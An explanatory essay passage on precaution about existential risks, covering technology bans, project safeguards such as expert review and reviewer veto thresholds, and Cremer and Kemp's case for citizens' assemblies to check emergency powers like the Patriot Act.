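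Caution about a technology can also require a lot of action. Cremer and Kemp complain that the leading scholars of existential risk dismiss bans on dangerous technologies too readily. They point out that the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 convention prohibited hostile uses of such techniques and seems to have curtailed further research. Diplomats had to negotiate that convention, so if everyone who worried about weather weapons had decided to do less, the research might have continued.

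### Safeguards for particular problems

People who worry about doing harm can also change how they work. The usual safeguards address different problems, so a safeguard that suits one project may be useless for another.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Drop options with very large downsides | Rare, enormous harms | Doing nothing has a very large downside too |
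| Ask experts for criticism | Side effects the founder has missed | The experts have missed them too |
| Follow the majority and allow no vetoes | One unusually optimistic or pessimistic person deciding for everybody | Most of the voters share a mistake |
| Start with a small, reversible trial | Permanent harm before anyone has learned much | The effects spread by themselves or take decades to appear |
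| Match the project to your skill | Mistakes that a more experienced person would avoid | An emergency leaves no time for training |

80,000 Hours recommends the first of these partly because estimates are unreliable. Suppose a project seems likely to do 100 units of good and 90 of harm, for a net value of +10. If the harm is 15 per cent larger than expected, the net value is −3.5. A project with 12 units of good and 2 of harm also has an expected net value of +10, but the same error only reduces it to +9.7. A funder choosing between them should choose the second. But 80,000 Hours admits that the options with the largest benefits often have the largest downsides, so a funder who always chose the project with less potential harm could miss the most valuable ones.

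Expert criticism is most useful to newcomers who think they have found an idea everybody else has overlooked. 80,000 Hours advises them to find out why more experienced people haven't tried it. Somebody may already have tried it and failed, or the idea may have a flaw hard to see from outside the field.

When critics disagree, somebody has to decide how many objections are enough to stop a project. Bostrom and colleagues' principle of conformity allows for a majority vote, while 80,000 Hours would let a significant minority stop one. Suppose ten reviewers each have an 80 per cent chance of correctly judging whether a project is good or harmful, and they make mistakes independently.

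| Reviewers who must object to stop a project | Good projects stopped | Harmful projects that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One | 89% | almost none |
| Three | 32% | 0.01% |
| Six | 0.6% | 3.3% |

If every reviewer has a veto, almost no project goes ahead. When good and harmful projects are equally common, blocking a project after three objections is better than requiring six if the typical harmful project does more than about ten times as much harm as the typical good one does good. This may well be true of experiments on dangerous viruses, but probably not of training courses for students. The number of objections needed to block a project should therefore depend on how bad its worst outcome could be.

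Small trials limit the damage people can do while they learn, but they cause some delay. 80,000 Hours considers it fine to follow unusual ideas in a private discussion or a small test, but urges more caution with steps that are hard to undo, such as rapid hiring. An organisation that grows too fast can shrink only by dismissing people, and in the meantime it needs more managers and trainers than a small field may have.

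80,000 Hours generally suggests working in an area for one to three years before leading a high-stakes project, and longer in very technical areas. It thinks a campaign to change government policy needs much more vetting than a few events at a university. It makes an exception for emergencies such as COVID-19, when some people who could help had no time to train for a year first. It doesn't think that everybody without experience should have done nothing.

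### Who should approve emergency measures?

Fear of a catastrophe can lead governments to take measures that are dangerous in themselves. Cremer and Kemp call this the "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use emergency powers to strengthen their own authority. The United States adopted the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The threat of sudden nuclear war helped justify letting the president alone order a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study which found that more people died in natural disasters when governments used more emergency provisions, after allowing for the severity of the disaster. This is suggestive, but governments may use more of these provisions when a disaster is already going badly.

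Cremer and Kemp are particularly worried by Bostrom's suggestion that some future technologies might be so destructive that only constant surveillance of everyone could protect civilisation. A would-be dictator could use this argument to take power permanently, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom was discussing what might be necessary if such a technology appeared, but they note that he also presented the idea in a policy journal and to the general public.

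Their remedy is democratic control. They want citizens' assemblies to discuss proposals for reducing existential risk, and a wider group of ordinary citizens to approve those proposals before they go ahead. One of their reasons is that the public will bear the risk. Another is that, in some mathematical models, diverse groups solve problems more accurately than uniform groups whose members are individually better. They also expect voters to reject measures that could kill a large share of the electorate.

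These are good reasons to want a check, but voters and their representatives can be frightened too. The US Senate, for example, passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1. A citizens' assembly that hears from both sides over several weekends would probably be harder to frighten into a rash decision.

The check could also work against safety if it applied only to people who want to reduce risk. A company can train a more powerful AI system without asking a citizens' assembly. If a proposal to restrain that company had to wait for the assembly, the delay would favour the company. Cremer and Kemp would avoid this by putting the technology itself under democratic control, but that is much harder to arrange than a review of researchers' policy proposals.

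Waiting for approval does the most harm in a fast-moving emergency. If infections double every four days, they grow more than 16,000-fold during an eight-week consultation. Citizens could instead decide in advance which powers a government may use in a pandemic, and for how long. Time limits alone may not be enough. Congress gave many of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers an expiry date, then made most of them permanent in 2006. Under a stricter rule, the government could act at once, but its emergency powers would end after a few months unless a citizens' assembly agreed to renew them. A few months would be enough time to hold the assembly.
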